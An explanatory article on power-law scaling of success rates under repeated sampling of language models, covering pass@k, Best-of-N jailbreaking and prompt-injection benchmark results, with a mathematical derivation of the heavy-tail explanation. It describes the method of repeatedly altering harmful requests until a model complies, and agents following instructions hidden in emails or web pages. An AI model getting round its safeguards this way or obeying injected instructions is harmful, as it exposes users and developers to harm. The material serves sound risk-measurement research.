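# How success rates grow when a language model is sampled many times: power laws, their cause and their use in forecasting

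## What is measured when a model gets many attempts

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each at random with probabilities it computes from the text so far. Its answers to the same question therefore usually differ from one attempt to the next. A model that fails a mathematics problem on the first try may solve it on the fortieth, and one that refuses a dangerous request ninety-nine times may comply on the hundredth.

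In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems and counted the problems with at least one correct solution. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and Lynch (2024) did much the same for jailbreaking, which means getting a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse. Their method repeats a harmful request in randomly altered forms until one of the answers is harmful. Both groups found that success grows with the number of attempts approximately as a power law, which might let a tester run a hundred attempts and forecast the result of ten thousand. Whether such a forecast is meaningful depends first on exactly what the curve measures.

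### Attempts, judges and success rates

The unit of measurement is the attempt, which is one model output for one prompt. A prompt is the problem, question or request given to the model. An output can be longer than a single reply. When Brown and colleagues asked a model to fix bugs in real software, each attempt was a whole session in which the model navigated the code and edited files over many turns.

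A judge then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The judge can be a proof-checking program for formal proofs, or a set of tests for code. In jailbreaking, it is often another language model, and "success" means a harmful answer, so developers want a low success rate. Some judges give grades, which are converted to success or failure because the statistics use only that result. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

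The per-prompt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given prompt succeeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It depends on the model, its settings and the judge as well as on the prompt.

N is the number of attempts per prompt for which we want a success rate, whether or not anyone has run that many (papers often write k). The measurement budget, n, is the number actually run. The success rate at N is the expected share of prompts with at least one success in N attempts. People who test code-writing models call it pass@k, Brown and colleagues call it coverage, and jailbreaking researchers call it the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that these are the same quantity. They prefer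 "success rate" because "coverage" suggests that a problem either is or is not solved after so many attempts, when the quantity is only a probability. The failure curve, F(N), is the expected share of prompts with no success in N attempts, or one minus the success rate at N.

The success rate at N measures how often at least one of N attempts gives a good answer, not whether that answer can be picked out from the rest. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised this rate, which they call coverage, from 82.9% to 98.44% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Over the same range, the best of the automatic methods they tried for choosing one final answer improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

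### From one prompt to many

Take one prompt. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all N fail is that number multiplied by itself N times, and the prompt has at least one success in every other case:

success rate at N for one prompt = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that separate completions of the same prompt meet this condition, but that test cases run on one program do not if a tester counts each as a separate attempt. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used logs of a small Llama model answering 500 mathematics problems, 256 times each in each of five sessions, to check whether a problem's success rate drifted between sessions. On a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together,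 they got about 0.0007. For the jailbreaking data, Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, concede that "independent attempts" is not fully correct there.

For a set of prompts, each with its own p, F(N) is the mean of (1 − p)^N over the prompts, and the success rate at N is 1 − F(N). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same average in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and report that it closely matches the curves they measured.

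Two prompts are enough to show how the average behaves. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on an easy prompt and 0.001 on a hard one.

| N | Easy prompt (p = 0.1) | Hard prompt (p = 0.001) | Success rate at N | F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 0.950 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 33.1% | 0.669 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 0.452 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 0.184 |

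At N = 1, the easy prompt supplies nearly all the success. By N = 100 it is almost always solved, so practically all further gains in the average come from the hard prompt. The shift appears earlier in the failures, where the hard prompt accounts for about half of F(N) at one attempt, three quarters at ten and practically all of it at a hundred.

The true success rate at N = 100 is 54.8%, but averaging the two values of p first and putting the result, 0.0505, into the one-prompt formula gives 99.4%. Bay and Yearick prove that averaging first always overestimates the success rate when the prompts have different values of p and the model gets more than one attempt.

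A ranking at N = 1 can therefore reverse at larger N. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two hypothetical sets of three problems, one with success probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the expected success rate is 53% on the first set and 13% on the second. With 20 attempts, it is 67% on the first and 84% on the second. The first set stays near two thirds until N reaches the hundreds because the problem with probability 0.001 is rarely solved before then.

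### Two kinds of decay

For a single prompt, each further attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt so far has failed by the same factor, 1 − p. This probability therefore decays exponentially, and halving it takes a fixed number of extra attempts, about 7 for the easy prompt above and about 693 for the hard one.

A power law has the form F(N) ≈ C·N^(−b), where C and b are constants and b is called the tail exponent. As Bay and Yearick note, each halving of F(N) requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, 2^(1/b). The tester has to double N for each halving if b = 1, and multiply it by about ten if b = 0.3. A larger b therefore means that the number of remaining prompts falls faster.

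The usual way to tell a power law from an exponential by eye is to plot F(N) against N on log-log axes, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by equal factors. A power law becomes a straight line with slope −b, since log F(N) = log C − b·log N. An exponential stays nearly flat until N comes close to 1/p, then falls increasingly steeply. For small p, its slope is about −pN, which is −1 at N = 1/p and −10 at N = 10/p.

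The curve for the two-prompt example has two such cliffs, one around N = 10 and the other around N = 1,000, and levels off a little below one half between them, so it is not a power law. With many prompts whose p spreads down towards zero in the right proportions, the cliffs are so close together that the average curve can be a straight line.

### Plotting −log(success rate) and plotting F(N)

Much of the literature does not plot F(N) at all. Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to the logarithm of coverage, and Schaeffer and colleagues write both their result and that of Hughes and colleagues as

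−log(success rate at N) ≈ a·N^(−b)

with a natural logarithm and a fitted constant a. The success rate is 1 − F(N), and −log(1 − F) equals F + F²/2 + F³/3 and so on. When F is small, everything after the first term is negligible and the two plots nearly coincide: at a success rate of 99%, −log(success rate) is 0.01005 and F is 0.01. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, rely on this when they connect their own formula, which is a power law in F(N), to the earlier fits.

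F(N) and −log(success rate) diverge at low success rates, because F(N) can never exceed 1 while −log(success rate) has no upper limit. In the two-prompt example, F(N) falls from 0.95 at one attempt to 0.18 at a thousand, and −log(success rate) falls from 2.99 to 0.20.

For Pythia 70M, a very small research model, on competition mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues report a = 8.026 and b = 0.194. Between 1 and 10,000 attempts, that fitted line drops sixfold, from 8.0 to 1.3. The same fit expressed as F(N) drops by only about a quarter, from 0.9997 to 0.74, and on log-log axes it bends downward over the whole range. So the two kinds of plot give the same exponent only when success is already close to 1, and a straight line in one is not evidence of a straight line in the other.

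### Repeating a prompt and altering it

There are two ways to make N attempts at a prompt, and p means something different in each. The first is to send the same text every time, so that the answers vary only because the model samples at random. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 unaltered harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

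The second way, which Hughes and colleagues used, is to draw a new augmentation for every attempt. An augmentation is a random change to the prompt that leaves the request recognisable, and some augmentations will make a harmful answer more likely than others. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a single random trial that includes a new altered prompt, a new answer and a new verdict from a judge that may be inconsistent. The p of a request is then an average over all the augmentations that the procedure could have drawn.

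The one-prompt formula still holds when a tester takes one answer per augmentation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) works out the general case, which allows several answers per augmentation, and shows that with one answer each, only the average of p over augmentations matters. Two requests with the same average then have the same success rate at every N, even if p varies more across augmentations for one than for the other. With several answers per augmentation, the average alone does not determine the success rate, because answers to the same augmentation all depend on how well it works and so are not independent attempts at the request.

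### Why large N matters

Feng and colleagues stress that attackers can automate their attempts and run thousands in parallel until one answer is harmful. Ordinary use also produces many attempts. Jones and colleagues compare a typical test, which uses hundreds to thousands of queries, with the billions that deployed models answer each day. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a jailbreaking technique that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in real-world use.

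Everyday traffic, however, consists mostly of different prompts, so it needs a different formula. If each of m prompts gets one attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It depends mostly on the prompts with the largest p, whereas F(N) at large N depends mostly on those with the smallest p. One attempt at each of the two prompts in the table gives a 10.1% chance of at least one success, almost all of it from the easy prompt.

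If every p is the same, the formula reduces to the one for a single prompt. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which gives an average of one harmful answer a day. In a footnote, they equate that average with the probability of at least one harmful answer, but the formula gives a probability of about 63%. The two are nearly equal only when the expected number of harmful answers is well below one.

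## The power laws reported for problem solving and jailbreaking

Developers of code-writing systems knew before 2024 that more attempts solve more problems. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. In 2024, Brown and colleagues made the first systematic study of the effect, covering several kinds of task and more than a dozen models, and looked for a formula to describe it. Later that year, Hughes and colleagues fitted the same formula to jailbreaking. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the success rates below don't describe current models. Later work has mostly tried to explain the shape of the curves.

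### Problem solving

Brown and colleagues chose five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Problems | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems | 128 | Known final answer |
| MATH | Solve harder mathematics problems | 128 | Known final answer |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Prove theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language | 130 | Proof checker |
| CodeContests | Write programs for contest problems | 140 | Test cases |
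| SWE-bench Lite | Resolve reported issues in real software | 300 | The software's own tests |

On the first four, they drew 10,000 attempts per problem from both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than those models accept, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available coding model, and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. All three models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o on every task when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts they all overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

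On SWE-bench Lite, the success rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Just five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51.

Brown and colleagues then tested weaker models on MATH and CodeContests and found that success rates grew more sharply. Pythia-160M, a small research model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests.

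Gemma's success rate rose more than 300-fold, but the failure curve F(N) fell only from 0.9998 to 0.929. Gemma solved just ten of the 140 problems (7.1%), and roughly 280 of its 1.4 million attempts (0.02%) were correct, so the whole curve up to N = 10,000 reflects how those successes happened to be spread among ten problems.

None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included less code than that of Llama and Gemma. A power law can't be fitted to these results, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and they are little help in predicting success with more attempts. A model that solved each of the 140 problems once in ten million attempts on average would most likely also have scored zero in this test, but it would solve nearly all of them with a hundred million attempts at each.

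### The fitted formula

Brown and colleagues took their formula from the technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI had related success on coding problems to the computation used in training. They put the number of attempts in place of training computation:

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and the fitted values of a and b are both negative. Rewritten with positive constants and N in place of k, this is the formula from the previous section, −log(success rate at N) ≈ a·N^(−b). To fit a and b, Brown and colleagues took about 40 values of N, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000, and searched for the constants that brought the predicted coverage closest to the measured coverage.

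Plotted against log N, the formula gives an S-shaped curve. The success rate rises slowly at first, fastest around 1/e (about 37%), and then levels off towards 100%. Near the steepest point the curve is almost straight, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 0.85·b to the success rate, or 25 percentage points if b = 0.3. Brown and colleagues could therefore fit a power law and also report that, for the Llama and Gemma models, coverage grew almost linearly with log N over several powers of ten.

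They also noticed that models from the same family have S-curves of similar steepness on a given task, with the weaker models' curves shifted to the right. To check this, they slid the curves sideways until all of them started from the same success rate, and the curves nearly overlapped. Within a family, a weak model therefore needs about the same multiple of attempts as a strong one to raise its success rate from one given level to another.

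Sliding a curve sideways changes only a in the formula. If a second model needs s times as many attempts as the first to reach each level of success, its constant is a·s^b and its exponent is still b. Models therefore have parallel S-curves exactly when they share an exponent.

Brown and colleagues say that these laws are less exact than the ones that relate a model's performance to its training, and they single out MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly deviates from the formula. They write that the relationship "often" follows an approximate power law, which is fair, since the results include one clear failure and one family with no curve at all.

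### Jailbreaking

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. They sent the requests as text to eight models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. They also tested six models with requests shown in images and four with spoken requests, with up to 7,200 attempts. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then reviewed every answer it marked as harmful. An answer counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

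With the full budget of text attempts, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the text models, about 50%. A single attempt with the unaltered request had succeeded on 0.6% of the requests (one of 159) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difference comes partly from the augmentations and partly from the number of attempts. Success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for speech.

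Much of the success came within the first hundred attempts per request, which jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of the requests and GPT-4o on 50%.

To fit the curve, Hughes and colleagues simulated 100 runs by resampling the recorded outcomes and averaged the success rates. They then plotted −log(success rate) against N on log-log axes and drew a straight line through the points, leaving out the first five. The line fitted well for many models and for all three kinds of input. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, but a differed considerably, which resembles the parallel curves that Brown and colleagues saw within model families.

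Results described as similar can still differ in ways that matter in practice. The success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply an average b of about 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. To halve −log(success rate), a tester would have to multiply the number of attempts by about twelve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about six for GPT-4o.

Hughes and colleagues also ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took on each model. The rankings agreed well between most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that took more attempts than others on one model tended to do so on other models. The agreement was weaker, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking. Even where the rankings were similar, the number of attempts a given request needed varied a great deal between models.

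### Curves that bent

Several of the jailbreaking curves departed from a straight line. The one for GPT-4o bent slightly downward, so success grew faster than the fitted power law. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large N. Hughes and colleagues write that such a plateau "incorrectly suggests a performance limit" and attribute it to their own procedure. They stopped attempting a request once the judge marked an answer as a success. If a person later overruled the judge, they counted the request as a failure but did not resume the attempts, so it could never become a success.

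Schaeffer and colleagues noted another exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on which success rose faster than a power law. They attribute this to how p was distributed over the requests for that model. Analyses of the same experiment have therefore reported both flattening and steepening Llama 3 curves, which shows how much the far end of a curve can depend on how a few late successes are handled. Biroli argues that best-of-N jailbreaking does not follow a clean power law at all.

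### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues wanted the formula mainly for forecasting. They fitted it to results for up to 1,000 attempts per request, extrapolated to the full number of attempts, and compared the forecast with the measured success rate.

| Input | Forecast for | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10,000 attempts | 4.4 percentage points |
| Images | 7,200 attempts | 6.3 percentage points |
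| Speech | 7,200 attempts | 2.5 percentage points |

These errors are small compared with the growth the forecasts had to predict. If the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was straight between 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, the success rate at 1,000 was about 62%. A tester who expected no further growth would have underestimated the rate at 10,000 by about 15 points.

However, the forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates, though they were accurate for models that ended with low ones, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. When judging how dangerous a model is, it is worse to forecast too low than too high. An error of a few points also matters more when the success rate is near 100%. If the true rate is 89% and the forecast is 4.4 points too low, the forecast share of requests for which every attempt fails is 15.4% instead of 11%, which is 40% too high.

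The forecasts also call for caution because they reached at most ten times beyond the data and concerned the same requests and models that had supplied the data. In addition, according to Hughes and colleagues' description of their resampling, they drew the simulated runs from each request's whole record, so a simulated run of 1,000 attempts could include a success that actually came much later. The test may therefore have been somewhat easier than a real forecast made after only 1,000 attempts.

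Hughes and colleagues add that the trend suggests the method may eventually succeed on any request, though they want confirmation at much larger N. The fitted formula can't provide that confirmation, because with positive a and b it approaches 100% as N grows, even if some requests would never succeed. Brown and colleagues similarly note that, with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem. The number of attempts needed is therefore what matters, and an estimate of it from a formula fitted up to 10,000 attempts may be badly wrong.

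### Results for recent models

Tests of prompt injection provide success rates at several budgets for more recent models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Each test scenario has a task for the agent and a harmful action that the attacker wants it to take. A scenario counts as one prompt in the statistics.

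The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at three attempt counts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results at two attempt counts for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through a graphical interface. Two system cards, which Anthropic published with new models, cover a later Gray Swan benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses a larger version of the benchmark.

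| Model | Success at smaller budgets | Success at the largest budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% at 1, 33.6% at 10 | 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% at 1 | 78.6% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% at 1 | 20.0% at 15 | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% at 1 | 2.0% at 15 | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% at 1, 3.6% at 10 | 4.8% at 15 | Anthropic, September |
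| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% at 1, 4.9% at 10 | 6.5% at 15 | Anthropic, September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% at 1, 0.7% at 10 | 1.0% at 15 | Anthropic, September |

Even the last row is one version behind, since Anthropic announced a successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rows are not comparable, as the two for Claude Opus 5 show. Between July and September the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September tests also ran with filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as happens in Anthropic's products. Success rates measured this way describe the combination of models and filters. In a separate test on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks in that test succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 that Fable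 5.1 answered itself.

In the later Gray Swan benchmark, each attempt uses an attack from a fixed collection instead of a random augmentation. People wrote these attacks in competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against several models. The September version has about 49 attacks per scenario, too few for a curve up to N = 1,000.

### What two or three budgets can test

Fitting a power law to the results for Claude Opus 4.6 gives b = 0.37, but two budgets are too few to test whether the law holds. The formula has two constants, which can be chosen to fit any two increasing success rates exactly. The figure of 78.6% probably also rests on very few scenarios. It equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic gives 14 as the number of scenarios in its later tests of this type. If this test also used 14, a single scenario changes the figure by about seven percentage points.

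A third budget allows one check of the power law, but the check is weak if the budgets are close together. The September figures for Claude Opus 5 pass it. A power law fitted to 0.4% at one attempt and 4.8% at 15 predicts 3.6% at 10, which matches the measured value, and 30% at 1,000. But the same three figures, after rounding, would also result if 9.5% of the scenarios succeeded with probability 0.046 per attempt and the others never did. The success rate could then never exceed 9.5%, about a third of the power law's forecast for 1,000 attempts.

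The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more informative because they span two powers of ten. The measured rate at 100 attempts was 63%, a little below the 68% predicted by a power law through the first two figures. On a benchmark with a few dozen scenarios, however, the choice of scenarios could account for a five-point gap. Whether the line flattens or steepens also depends on which quantity is plotted. Between the first and second tenfold increase in N, the exponent for −log(success rate) falls from 0.45 to 0.37, while the exponent for F(N) rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

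Two or three budgets are still enough to show that the scenarios differ in difficulty. If p were 4.7% in every scenario for Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached 99% at 100 attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had a single p of its own across scenarios, it would have reached 38% at 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20%.

A proper test of the power law might not require more attempts. In its coding tests, Gray Swan makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic publishes the overall share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success. If the attempts within a scenario are interchangeable, the number of successes in each scenario would be enough to estimate the success rate within N attempts, for every N from 1 to 200.

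## Why averaging over unequal prompts produces a power law

Each prompt's failure probability decays exponentially, yet the average over a whole benchmark approximately follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this mathematically. They show that the distribution of p near zero determines whether the average follows a power law and, if so, its tail exponent b.

### From many exponentials to one power

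With a large set of prompts, a density f(p) can describe how p varies between them. The area under f between two values of p is the share of prompts in that range. The average of (1 − p)^N over the prompts then becomes an integral:

F(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · f(p) dp

When N is large, only prompts with small p contribute much to the average of (1 − p)^N. For every p above 0.01, (1 − p)^N is below 0.99^N, which is about 0.00004 at N = 1,000 and shrinks exponentially as N grows. For small p, log(1 − p) is nearly −p, so e^(−Np) can replace (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, e^(−Np) is 0.3679 and (1 − p)^N is 0.3677.

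Now suppose that the density close to zero is approximately a power of p, f(p) ≈ c·p^(b−1), with positive constants c and b. The integral becomes

F(N) ≈ c ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) · e^(−Np) dp

The upper limit can be infinity because the added part is negligible. Substituting u = Np, so that p = u/N and dp = du/N, moves N outside the integral:

F(N) ≈ c·N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du = c·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

The last integral defines the gamma function, Γ(b), which is constant for a fixed b (Γ(0.4) is about 2.22). The result is a power law with tail exponent b. The constant C in the earlier formula F(N) ≈ C·N^(−b) equals c·Γ(b).

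The same result follows without the integral. After N attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, and most with p well below 1/N have not. F(N) is therefore roughly proportional to the share of prompts with p below 1/N. For the density above, the share with p below any small x is (c/b)·x^b. Multiplying N by ten divides the threshold 1/N by ten and this share by 10^b, whatever the value of N, as a power law requires.

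### The theorem and its converse

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result in both directions. In the first theorem, they assume that, for all p below some threshold, f(p) equals c·p^(b−1) plus an error that shrinks faster than p^(b−1) by some power of p. Then the ratio of −log(success rate at N) to c·Γ(b)·N^(−b) approaches 1 as N grows. The same holds for F(N), since −log(success rate at N) and F(N) are nearly equal when failures are rare.

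The second theorem infers the density of prompts near zero from the curve. If −log(success rate at N) approaches A·N^(−b) for large N, with a positive constant A, then the density f must approach (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) near zero. The theorem needs regularity conditions, which rule out densities that oscillate wildly near zero. As written, these conditions also require f to be continuous at p = 0. That excludes every case with b below 1, where the density becomes infinite at zero, and all the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted are below 0.5. Requiring instead that the density be continuous and decreasing just above zero avoids the problem. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical result, shows without such conditions that the share of prompts with p below x must approach A·x^b/Γ(b+1) for small x.

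Several familiar distributions meet the requirement, and others fail it.

| Distribution of p | Density close to p = 0 | F(N) at large N |
|---|---|---|
| Same p for every prompt | Zero | Exponential |
| Uniform from 0 to an upper limit | Constant | Power law, b = 1 |
| Uniform between two positive limits | Zero | Essentially exponential |
| Beta(α, β) | Proportional to p^(α−1) | Power law, b = α |
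| Kumaraswamy(α, β), a close relative of the beta | Proportional to p^(α−1) | Power law, b = α |
| Continuous Bernoulli with λ below 1/2, highest at 0 and falling exponentially towards 1 | Constant | Power law, b = 1 |
| Reciprocal, proportional to 1/p between two positive limits | Zero | Essentially exponential |

The reciprocal distribution can contain many hard prompts, but none with p below its lower limit. Once N is well above one divided by that limit, the model starts to succeed on even the hardest prompts, and F(N) falls rapidly. For the power law to continue indefinitely, there must be prompts at every scale of p down to zero, and enough of them. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which adapts the proof, includes densities that vanish faster than any power of p near zero, for which F(N) falls faster than any power law.

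### What is heavy about the tail

Schaeffer and colleagues call the required distribution of p heavy-tailed. The term usually describes quantities such as wealth, where a few values are enormous, but p lies between 0 and 1, and the tail they mean is the one near zero. For b below 1, the density there grows without limit, but F(N) can follow a power law without this. With b = 1 the density is flat near zero, and with b = 2 it falls to zero in proportion to p. Both cases still give power laws, though steeper ones than when b is below 1.

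The expected number of attempts until the first success, 1/p, has a heavy tail in the usual sense, known as a Pareto tail. It exceeds t exactly when p is below 1/t, so the share of prompts that need more than t attempts on average is approximately (c/b)·t^(−b).

If b is 1 or less, the mean of 1/p over the distribution is infinite. A real benchmark has a finite number of prompts, so its mean is finite unless some prompts never succeed, but it depends mostly on the few hardest prompts and tends to grow as the benchmark gets larger. The median is therefore a better measure of how many attempts a typical prompt needs.

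### A worked example

The beta distribution is convenient because it gives F(N) exactly. Its density is p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), divided by a constant that makes the total area 1. Schaeffer and colleagues derive

F(N) = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N))

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean of p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. About 30% of the prompts have p below 0.01, 12% have p below 0.001 and 4.8% have p below 0.0001. Near zero the density is approximately 0.76·p^(−0.6), so the tail exponent is 0.4. For large N, the formula approaches 1.69·N^(−0.4).

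| N | F(N) | 1.69·N^(−0.4) | Success rate | −log(success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.689 | 9.1% | 2.398 |
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 40.7% | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 73.6% | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 89.4% | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 95.8% | 0.043 |

On log-log axes, F(N) curves at first and then straightens. The magnitude of its slope is 0.19 over the first tenfold increase in N, then 0.35, 0.39 and 0.40 over the next three. Over the same four steps, the slope of −log(success rate) has magnitudes of 0.43, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.41, so its curve looks almost straight from the first attempt, though somewhat steeper than the true exponent implies.

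The theorem concerns large N, so it can't explain why the curve looks nearly straight at the left end. At N = 1, the limiting power law gives a failure share of 1.69, which is impossible. The curve looks nearly straight there because the logarithm stretches the scale at low success rates, which largely cancels the bend in F(N).

A straight line at low success rates is therefore weak evidence about the hard tail. Consider two altered distributions that differ from the original only in the 4.8% of prompts with p below 0.0001. In one, these prompts never succeed, and in the other, they all have p = 0.0001 exactly. Up to N = 100, neither change moves −log(success rate) by more than 0.2%, so no realistic test could distinguish the three distributions. At N = 100,000, the share of prompts without a success is 1.7% in the original distribution, 4.8% if the altered prompts never succeed, and about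 two in a million if they all have p = 0.0001.

In the beta example, prompts with no success after N attempts have an average probability of 0.4/(4.4 + N) of succeeding on the next one. This probability starts at 9.1% and falls to 0.38% after a hundred attempts and 0.04% after a thousand. It falls because easier prompts tend to succeed early and drop out, leaving a set that is harder on average, although each prompt's difficulty stays the same. Whenever F(N) follows a power law, this probability is approximately b/N at large N, so the number of further attempts needed to reduce F(N) by a given fraction grows in proportion to the attempts already made.

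### Older uses of the same mathematics

Fertility researchers have a model with the same structure, the beta-geometric model, which *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* credits to Bongaarts. In this model, each couple has a constant probability of conceiving in each menstrual cycle, and this probability follows a beta distribution across couples. The share of couples who have not conceived after N cycles is then F(N). A couple's prospects appear to worsen with each unsuccessful cycle, although their own probability stays constant.

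Psychologists studying practice and memory found that average curves can differ in form from individual ones. Group averages often follow a power function of the amount of practice, known as the power law of learning. However, *On the time course of short-term forgetting* cites an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 skill-learning experiments, in which an exponential fit more than 80% of individual cases better than a power function did. The paper's own data, on forgetting in the sense of balance, show the same pattern. The error of individual fits was on average 31% larger for a power function than for an exponential, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points.

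Murre and Chessa (2011) proved in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* that averaging can produce power functions in this way. In the standard textbook case, the decay rates follow a gamma distribution. As Novikov (2026) explains in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, the average of the exponentials is then (1 + st)^(−α), where t is time, s is a scale constant and α is the shape parameter of the gamma distribution. Near zero, a gamma density is proportional to the rate raised to the power α − 1, and Schaeffer and colleagues need the density of p to have the same form near zero.

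Novikov warns that the shape of a power-law curve doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. Identical curves can come from differences between learners, from differences in how often a learner meets each situation, or from the mathematical structure of the problem that a training algorithm is solving. The mechanism is easier to investigate in repeated sampling than in human learning, because a language model does not learn from its earlier attempts if each one starts afresh. A tester can therefore estimate p separately for each prompt and look at the distribution directly.

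In machine learning, the argument first served to explain why errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, considers a learner that only memorises. Each example has one of infinitely many features, and feature i turns up with probability θᵢ. The learner makes an error only when it meets a feature for the first time, so after n examples the expected error is

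Σ θᵢ·(1 − θᵢ)^n

This is another mixture of exponentials. According to Hutter, common features dominate the error at first and rarer ones later, with each phase decaying more slowly than the one before. If there are only finitely many features, the rarest eventually dominates the error, which then falls exponentially. If the feature frequencies θᵢ follow Zipf's law, which approximately describes word frequencies in text, θᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive α, and the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

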